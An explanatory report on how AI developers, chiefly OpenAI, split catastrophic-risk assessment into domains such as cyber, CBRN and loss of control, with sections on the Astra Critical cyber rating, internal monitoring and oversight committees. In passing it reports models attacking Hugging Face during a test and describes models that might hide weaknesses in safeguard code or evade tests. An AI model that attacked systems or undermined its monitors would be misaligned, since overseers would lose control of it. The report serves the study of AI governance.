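# How AI Risk Assessment Is Divided by Domain, and Which Harms Fall Between the Divisions

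## What are risk domains and capability thresholds?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and the government bodies that test it, assess the danger of a new model by *risk domain*, a category of harm or capability that they assess as a unit. Specialists in biology and chemistry ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In the domain of cyber offence, computer security specialists ask whether it could help someone break into computers or networks. Others ask whether its makers could lose control of it. Within a domain, assessors check whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

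Thresholds of this kind already affect which models reach the public and in what form. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had met the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

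### Frontier safety frameworks

A developer sets out the severe risks it assesses, the thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model reaches one in a published document called a *frontier safety framework*. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) The research organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The policy described levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed later that year with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a plan to run evaluations in several "Tracked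 Risk Categories" and report the risk level before and after safeguards.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write protocols of the same sort, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since built on the idea, so some developers now also publish a *compliance framework* to meet a law or code. OpenAI (2026) published its own in May and described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the two documents do not list the same domains.

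### How a framework works

A developer chooses a domain, writes a threat model for it, sets a threshold, tests its models against the threshold and applies safeguards to those that reach it. OpenAI's documents describe this procedure in the most detail.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose its risk domains. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a Tracked Category if there is a plausible causal path from it to severe harm, if the company can build tests that closely track the risk, if the harm would be severe, if the harm could not have been caused with the tools available in 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that fail one of these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds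 for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), written on behalf of its members, which are large AI developers, gives a similar test but does not require that the risk be measurable.

A *severity definition* sets how large the potential harm must be for a risk to be in scope, whatever causes it. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets the threshold at death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the threshold is a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The dollar amounts in the two definitions differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation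 of global systems as examples, and deals with statutory numbers elsewhere.

A severity definition states how severe a harm must be to count, while a list of domains determines where a company looks for such harms. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Under the compliance document, fifty-one deaths count however they come about. OpenAI uses research and consultation to get from its definition of severe harm to four categories, and fifty-one deaths caused in a way that fits none of those categories would still meet the definition.

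After choosing a domain, the developer writes a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the model and how. Its core is the *harm pathway*, the sequence of steps from a model's ability to an actual harm. For example, a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, an extortionist uses the flaw to shut down the hospital's systems, and patients go without treatment. Analysts can start with a catastrophe and work back to what AI would add, or start with what models can do and work forward. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two. Analysts draw on forecasting studies, expert surveys and tabletop exercises because most of these harms have little precedent. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews and approves the threat model for each Tracked Category.

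The developer uses the threat model to identify which ability would significantly increase the risk, and describes that ability as a threshold. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at Critical creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to novices (people with a basic technical background) in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

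"Meaningful help" is usually measured as *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from a model over what other available tools, such as a library or a search engine, would give. The amount of uplift depends on which tools the developer chooses for comparison. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed date keeps the comparison consistent, but it may hold back a cautious company while its rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. If developers instead compare each model with whatever is already on the market, each release adds only a little to the one before, and the total danger can climb without any one model accounting for much of it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

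Testing comes next, and its results are less clear-cut than the word "threshold" suggests. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that it can easily repeat for each new model. These measure proxies, such as scores on sets of technical tasks, and OpenAI states that they can help rule a threshold out but cannot by themselves establish that a model has reached it. To decide that, it adds evidence from outside experts and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and then makes an overall judgement. Where it cannot rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on 7 August that Astra *might* be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its monitoring from that day, more than three weeks before it settled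 the question.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the Critical entry in its table of thresholds, the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, citing the early evidence on Astra and a separate security incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

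Anthropic now commits to less at each threshold than it did in 2023. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and, separately, more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone.

The *owner* of a risk is the named person or team that must assess it and answer for the result, such as a head of biosecurity testing who must sign off a model's biology results before release. Published frameworks don't always identify these owners. In the responsibility section of its compliance document, OpenAI names one legal entity responsible for compliance in California and another for the European Union, but no owner for any single domain. Named teams can also change, or their status can be disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and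 says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The categories in current use

Most of the risk domains that developers list fall under five headings. *CBRN* refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. *Cyber* covers AI that helps with or automates attacks on computer systems. The third heading is AI that speeds up AI research, including its own improvement. Developers have often grouped this with autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. *Harmful manipulation*, which some earlier documents call persuasion, is the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some of these abilities, including breaking into computers and acting autonomously, also count as *enabling capabilities*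 because they do harm mainly by making other harms possible.

The table gives the latest versions found for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Google DeepMind column rests on METR's survey of December 2025.

| Domain | Anthropic, safety framework, July 2026 | OpenAI, safety framework, April 2025 | OpenAI, compliance framework, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, safety framework v3.0, from METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
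| CBRN | Chemical and biological only | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | No threshold | Tracked | Yes | Yes |
| AI research, self-improvement, autonomy | Automated research and development | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy under research | Self-improvement, under loss of control | Machine-learning research |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Outside the framework | Listed, without tiers | Yes |
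| Loss of control | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | No category of that name; evasion of tests and safeguards under research | Yes, tiers mostly exploratory | Misalignment |

A "yes" in the table can cover only part of a domain. OpenAI's compliance document lists all four parts of CBRN, but its two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, and the company says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. An empty cell can mean that a company addresses the risk outside its safety framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI placed persuasion outside that framework and pointed instead to its rules for model behaviour, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations into misuse.

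Other developers have shorter or more unusual lists. In METR's survey, Meta listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while NVIDIA's list resembled other developers' but added unlawful discrimination at scale. The lists also change quickly. The survey listed CBRN weapons and cyber operations for Anthropic, based on a version of its policy that the company has since replaced.

### A harm that crosses three domains

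The examples so far stay inside one domain. A *cross-domain chain* is a harm pathway whose steps fall under two or more separately assessed domains. Suppose a small group wants to cause mass casualties with a hazardous material. It must get into a computer system, understand certain technical properties of the material, and run a deception campaign so that the people who could intervene do not act in time. The group has an AI model to help with each step.

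Under OpenAI's written thresholds, the cyber team in this invented case checks whether the model can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It cannot; it only helps a person break into a weakly defended system. The team for biology and chemistry checks whether the model enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. It does not, because the group only wants to understand a material that already exists. No team tests the deception before release, since OpenAI believes that monitoring after deployment may suit manipulation better. The people monitoring may find a batch of misleading messages, but nothing in the messages shows what they are for.

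Each team has done its job correctly, and the model has crossed no threshold. The model may still add serious risk, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the group has a one-in-ten chance of managing each of the three parts unaided and a three-in-ten chance with the model, and that success in one part does not affect the others. The whole plan then succeeds one time in a thousand unaided and 27 times in a thousand with the model. A team that measured the gain in its own part would have found a threefold rise from a low base, while the chance of completing the whole plan rose 27-fold.

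The multiplication can also favour the defenders. The group needs all three parts, so a safeguard that reliably blocks any one of them defeats the plan, even if the team that built it never considered the other two. A chain of hard steps is also less likely to succeed than any single step in it, so a developer with limited staff could reasonably focus on plans with fewer steps. An invented example cannot show how often real plans would look like this one, or how much a model would help at each step.

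OpenAI does recognise some combinations. It warns that a model strong in both cyber operations and long-range autonomy could get past the company's own technical safeguards and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the whole framework, can also see results from several domains together. But it approves threat models that the company writes category by category, and the plan described here belongs to no category. This leaves it unclear who is responsible for the chain.

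## Who assesses what inside developers and government institutes?

At OpenAI, specialists test a new model one risk domain at a time and send their findings to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee advises the chief executive, whose decision the board can reverse. If anyone notices a harm that crosses several domains, it will probably be this committee, because its members read the findings on cyber, biology and AI research side by side.

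### The teams at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, described the company's safety teams in the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The page is a copy of another outlet's live blog, so the details need some caution. In this account, a safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team deals with the Preparedness Framework, and an alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values. A model policy team writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. About 200 people work on safety in total.

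The list does not show how safety systems and preparedness split the testing. OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 treated them as separate functions, listing a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it.

The tests follow the three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, testers check what help the model gives at each of five stages, from the first idea for a biological threat to its release, and whether the model can use relevant tools itself, for instance to order materials online. In cybersecurity, they test whether it can automate attacks or find and exploit software flaws.

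OpenAI measures AI self-improvement by its effect on the company's own research. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can carry out AI research entirely by itself. An early sign of this would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. A later sign would be an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

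In all three categories, testers try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could, using its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses requests. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

OpenAI divides safeguards by the source of harm rather than by subject. It distinguishes harm done by malicious people using a model from harm done by a misaligned model, which acts against its makers' intentions. To counter malicious users, the company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and allow only trusted users access. To counter a misaligned model, it can monitor each action, require human approval and limit which tools the model may use. Many of these measures work across domains. For example, closing an abusive account can stop a cyber plot or a biological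 one, whichever team was worried about that customer.

OpenAI handles persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, so the Tracked Category tests don't cover it. Based on Kolter's list, work on persuasion would fall mostly to the model policy team and the investigators, who don't measure cyber or biological ability before a release.

### The Safety Advisory Group

In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI committed to setting up the Safety Advisory Group. The beta also provided for a workstream dedicated to looking for new kinds of risk, the "unknown unknowns". Version 2, from April 2025, has no workstream of that name and instead describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research, outside experts, industry bodies and government.

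The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. The chair makes any final decision the group needs.

The group reviews two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. After reviewing it, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each one, how well that safeguard works, and the estimated remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes other conditions.

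The group has no veto, and OpenAI's leadership can make the final decision without its participation. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but the board itself holds the power to reverse them. Under the compliance framework, OpenAI also gives the directors of its Irish company oversight of systemic risk for European purposes.

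Under this arrangement, assessing the earlier example of a small group that combines a cyber intrusion, knowledge of a hazardous material and a deception campaign would depend largely on the Safety Advisory Group's initiative. If no test result reaches the level that OpenAI has set as a sign of danger, the committee may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. OpenAI prepares safeguards for models that reach a threshold, or look likely to, so nobody would have to write down how the harm could happen. The committee could still order a deep dive into the combination, since a deep dive can include any activity it requests, but a member would have to think of the combination first.

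OpenAI's framework includes a few links between domains. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the proposed response is a separate safeguards report on misalignment. If testers find that a model can undermine its safeguards, for example by hiding weaknesses in the safeguards' code, the case for those safeguards must hold up against that ability too. Both rules deal with a model acting by itself, so neither would catch a person who uses a little help from each of three domains.

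Little is public about how the committee works in practice. The framework doesn't list its members. A company spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the committee. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI keeps a record of the committee's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing a model. It doesn't promise to publish the committee's recommendation, so outsiders may never learn whether the leadership followed it.

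### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any domain. At the start of August 2026, the company's internal evaluations showed large advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, the ability to write and run software with little supervision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) describes how these results and expert assessments led the company to conclude overnight that it could not rule out Critical capability.

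By 18 August, OpenAI required its strictest security measures for all work involving Astra, and a significant number of workloads were paused until staff could move them to better protected systems. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools inside the company, whereas earlier monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest.

Unlike the domain tests, the monitoring brings OpenAI's teams together. Automated detectors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, none of which belongs to a single subject team. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at once. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing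 cost of the activity it covers. The system covers only OpenAI's own training and testing, so it would not detect a customer assembling a plan from several harmless-looking requests.

OpenAI next tested Astra against the cyber threshold itself. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. In one result, Astra found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to move from an ordinary account to full control of the machine, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Each flaw alone may have been less useful to an attacker than the combination. The cyber testers caught the combination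 because all its steps lay within their domain.

OpenAI announced the Critical finding on 1 September and released the model later that month. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The release included stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* says cover both misuse and misalignment. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

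After launch, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the new results to the card on 22 September. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, a significant change in how people can use a model may call for a new assessment, because the earlier reports may no longer apply.

Under OpenAI's written procedure, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence on Astra and the leadership should have made the decision. In its August notices, OpenAI attributes the findings only to the company as a whole. OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

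In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical, the company was still rewriting the framework, and most of the text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In August 2026, while the company was deciding what to do about Astra, the *Financial Times* reported that it had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible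 for biological and cyber risks.

The newspaper reported that OpenAI called the change part of streamlining ahead of the company's planned stock market listing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to the business news site Calcalist.

OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) gave the same statement and apologised for its earlier article. It added that, to Engadget's understanding, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head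 of preparedness.

According to both accounts, subject leaders look after cyber and biology, and the work continues. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February, left the post after about five months but stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. His is the only change of role that both accounts support, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

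The disagreement is over whether the subject leaders still form a team. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, and The Next Web kept its original article below OpenAI's denial. OpenAI has not published an organisation chart that would settle the matter. The Next Web noted that the company had not previously said that the work reports to Jain.

An earlier change makes it harder to tell what "disbanded" means here. In April 2025, after another head of preparedness moved to a different job, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and brought its governance together under the Safety Advisory Group. If that was accurate, the Preparedness team of 2026 may already have been a loose grouping, and the July change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Alternatively, Scandinaro may have rebuilt a central team after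 February, and OpenAI may then have taken it apart again. No public evidence supports either version.

For harms that cross domains, a team's reporting line is more informative than its name. According to OpenAI, the three subject leaders all report to Jain, so one manager can compare their findings before anything reaches the Safety Advisory Group. But the spokesperson mentioned nobody whose job is to work out how the risks combine. The statement also covers only the three Tracked Categories, leaving out harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological risks, and the parts of loss of control other than self-improvement, all of which appear in OpenAI's compliance framework.

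The Next Web gave arguments both for a central team and for placing specialists with the engineers. With a named team in charge, regulators, journalists and OpenAI's own staff knew whom to hold to a threshold decision. But warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit with the engineers may act on them sooner. OpenAI slowed Astra after the team's reported breakup, so some part of the company could still hold a model back. The Next Web noted that the order of events does not show whether the reorganisation made that easier or harder.

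At about the same time, in July, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Axios reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had also left, and cited a *Wired* report that the alignment teams were in a messy reorganisation. The Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness, whose posts the compliance framework lists separately, had therefore both left those posts within three months of its publication.

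David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned at the start of October and published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling the company's culture broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they emerge, and that the industry should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. Robinson's work on the reports gives his criticism weight, but as reported it concerns the pace and habits of the whole company and does not show that dividing the work by subject caused any particular failure.

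Madry returned to OpenAI later the same month. He had led Preparedness until OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024, and he left in May 2026. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to return to work on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. Altman described the job as taking on the safety challenges of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Neither Madry nor Pachocki gave a formal title, so it is unclear whether Madry has any authority over the subject leaders or a seat on the Safety Advisory Group.

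### Other developers and government institutes

Other developers have also put a person or committee above the domain tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could approve the response when a model came close to a threshold. Both companies have since revised these documents.

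The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has divided its testing in a similar way. Its early results on five models, published in May 2024, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards as separate topics. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, so it reviews both the models and how companies assess risk.

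OpenAI's procedures involve public bodies at a few points. Its framework provides for consulting the US government on nuclear and radiological risks. For the most capable models it sells in Europe, OpenAI prepares a Safety and Security Model Report and decides at least every six months whether to update it. It may also bring in outside evaluators, or ask independent experts to help the Safety Advisory Group judge a release. Under the framework, these experts should have deep knowledge of a relevant domain, such as biological risk, so their advice can also be divided by subject.

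## Why divide assessment among specialists, and what does the division cost?

Developers split risk assessment by subject mainly because few people can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a server flaw would really help an attacker. The split also lets a company turn a vague worry into a test and make someone responsible for the result. Its drawbacks are harder to see from outside, and much of what researchers know about them comes from organisations that had the same problem long before AI companies did.

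### The case for specialists

A nuclear reactor has one purpose, so its engineers know roughly what could go wrong with it. An AI developer sells a general-purpose tool and has to anticipate a far wider range of harms, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The Forum reserves the strictest procedures for a few extreme risks and leaves the rest to a company's ordinary risk management. By June 2025, all its members had frameworks covering at least two of three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour. Governments generally agree that these are dangers, and international law already addresses some of them, so companies have a stronger basis for strict rules here than for harms that cultures judge differently.

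A narrow domain also gives testers something definite to measure. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four ways to set a threshold in biology. A company could limit the risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of an attack, but nobody can yet estimate that reliably. It could limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to check but a poor guide, because a larger training run doesn't always produce a more dangerous model. It could write an attack scenario and estimate how much the model would contribute, though complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write. Or it could name an ability and test for it. A model's abilities are a weaker guide to the final danger than a probability would be, but testers can measure them, and most companies have chosen this kind of threshold for biology.

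Their versions barely differ. The question in each is whether the model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Most also cover chemical weapons, and some cover radiological and nuclear weapons too. The Forum divides the question by the steps where such attempts usually stall, such as acquiring materials or troubleshooting a protocol, and matches methods to each step. Biosafety experts can probe whether a model produces or assesses dangerous ideas. Uplift studies, which compare how non-experts perform with and without the model, suit the practical steps.

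A generalist interpreting the results could easily overrate a model that repeats a textbook, or miss the one troubleshooting tip that matters. A fluent answer can be useless in practice, because an attacker may still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. Even specialists have to use judgement, because the companies have no shared definition of "significant" help, and the Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model has reached the threshold.

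Secrecy is another reason for small expert teams, since a few people with security clearance can see material, on nuclear weapons for instance, that a whole company cannot. Safeguards also differ by subject. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to get past controls on materials and laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. A hacker may need only a computer, so preventing misuse depends more on the developer, and OpenAI has therefore reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for vetted users. Some measures work in every domain, but a specialist can better judge when they are enough.

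Dividing assessment also helps with accountability. The Forum favours thresholds as "if-then" triggers because they stop companies from adding protections too early or too late. If a named person owns a threshold, others can ask that person whether the model has reached it, whereas under a general duty to look out for danger, nobody has a specific question to answer.

A good specialist team can also look beyond its own subject. The Forum suggests that uplift studies in biology could test whether a model helps attackers avoid the police, and it warns assessors not to view abilities in isolation. A biology team that follows this advice would examine many non-biological steps toward a biological weapon. This answers much of the worry about cross-domain chains that end in a harm some team already covers, but it doesn't help with chains whose final harm no team covers.

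### Information that stays inside the unit

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In the hours before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could affect the rubber seals between the boosters' segments and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

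In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) drew on an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had followed NASA's rules. The group responsible for the boosters had seen damage on earlier flights, studied each case and judged it acceptable, until flying with damage became routine. Her finding contradicted the explanation accepted for years, that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule.

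Vaughan argues that people outside the group did not step in because of *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's structure makes it hard to know what goes on inside it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Staff in one unit can't observe another unit's work and may not understand its technical language, and summaries leave things out. Rules that require everyone to receive more documents can lead people to read fewer of them.

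NASA's Flight Readiness Review was meant to prevent this by bringing all parts of the organisation together before a launch. Staff circulated their risk assessments in advance, presented them in person and faced aggressive questions from people whose only job was to find flaws. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, too many for reviewers to master, so they relied on briefings and could challenge only what the working groups presented. The booster group defended its position with numbers, and NASA's top administrators came to accept it.

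On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's staff muted the line to confer, and their managers reversed the engineers' advice not to launch. When the call resumed, nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be called off. Some participants kept useful information to themselves because they didn't consider themselves expert enough. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear connection. The data had been available that night, but nobody had combined it this way.

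OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position to NASA's reviewers, since it works mainly from reports on the subject teams' results. But it has far less to read, with three Tracked Categories rather than 60 million parts, and it can ask for further tests. A more important difference is that one NASA group misjudged its own component, while in the invented three-part plot every team judges its own part correctly.

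Elsewhere in her article, Vaughan draws a closer match from research into corporate offences. Employees may each do something legitimate as part of a chain of actions by people they never see. Together the actions may break the law, even though no employee has made an error that a reviewer could find.

Vaughan argues that the conditions behind structural secrecy exist in every organisation, but a single case can't show how often they lead to disaster. NASA's loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 seems to be a second case, though not fully independent evidence, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the accident report that linked the two, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

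### A case with nobody in charge

The 9/11 Commission thought the common criticism that American intelligence agencies had failed to "connect the dots" before the attacks of 11 September 2001 described only a symptom. The commissioners regularly asked witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganising the government in their 2004 report, concludes that nobody had been firmly in charge of any of the cases they examined. No official could draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government, give tasks to different agencies and take obstacles to someone who could remove them.

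US intelligence agencies were organised around how they collected information, such as intercepted messages, satellite images or human sources, and none of them held everything relevant to a plot. In January 2000, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the September 11 hijackers. Other agencies could have had it by asking, but none did. Secrecy rules let officials share information only with people who could show a need for it, so someone had to know in advance who would need it. Officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

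The commissioners also distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which agencies define the problem together from the start. A biology team that asks its cyber colleagues how easily someone could break into a laboratory's computers is cooperating, because the biology team still defines the problem. If no team is responsible for a plan, nobody asks for help. Andrew Maynard uses the term *orphan risk* for a risk that no part of an organisation has the job of managing.

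The barriers inside an AI company are much lower than those the Commission described. The director of central intelligence could not dismiss most of the other agencies' senior managers and had little control over their money. An AI company's chief executive can order two teams to share their results, and OpenAI says its subject leaders all report to one person. The comparison fits better between organisations. If someone uses one company's model for one step of a plan and a rival's for the next, neither company sees the whole plan. Both also have commercial and security reasons to keep their findings private.

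Sharing information would also help AI assessors less than it could have helped the intelligence agencies. The agencies were dealing with real people who left traces, whereas a team testing a model before release is looking for plans that may not exist yet, so someone has to imagine them first. The 9/11 Commission named imagination as one of four failures, along with policy, capabilities and management, so even a well-run joint unit would have dealt with only part of what went wrong.

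### Losses that arrive together

Dividing assessment among separate units can also lead to errors when their results are combined. Suppose that three departments of a bank each face a one-in-twenty chance of a disastrous year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three departments have a disastrous year at once is 1 in 8,000. If all three have bet on American house prices, it may be close to one in twenty. Each department's estimate would be correct in both cases. *Enterprise-wide risk management* is meant to catch this by having a firm look at all its exposures together instead of leaving each department to manage its own.

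Seven supervisory agencies from five countries questioned eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms about how they had managed risk during the 2007 mortgage crisis. They published the results as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The biggest losses came from securities tied to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Several firms discovered that their total exposure was larger than they had first recognised. Some had also promised to back financing vehicles that they kept off their balance sheets, and these vehicles needed money just when it was hard to raise. The group found that the firms that avoided such problems looked at exposures across the whole firm and shared information more effectively.

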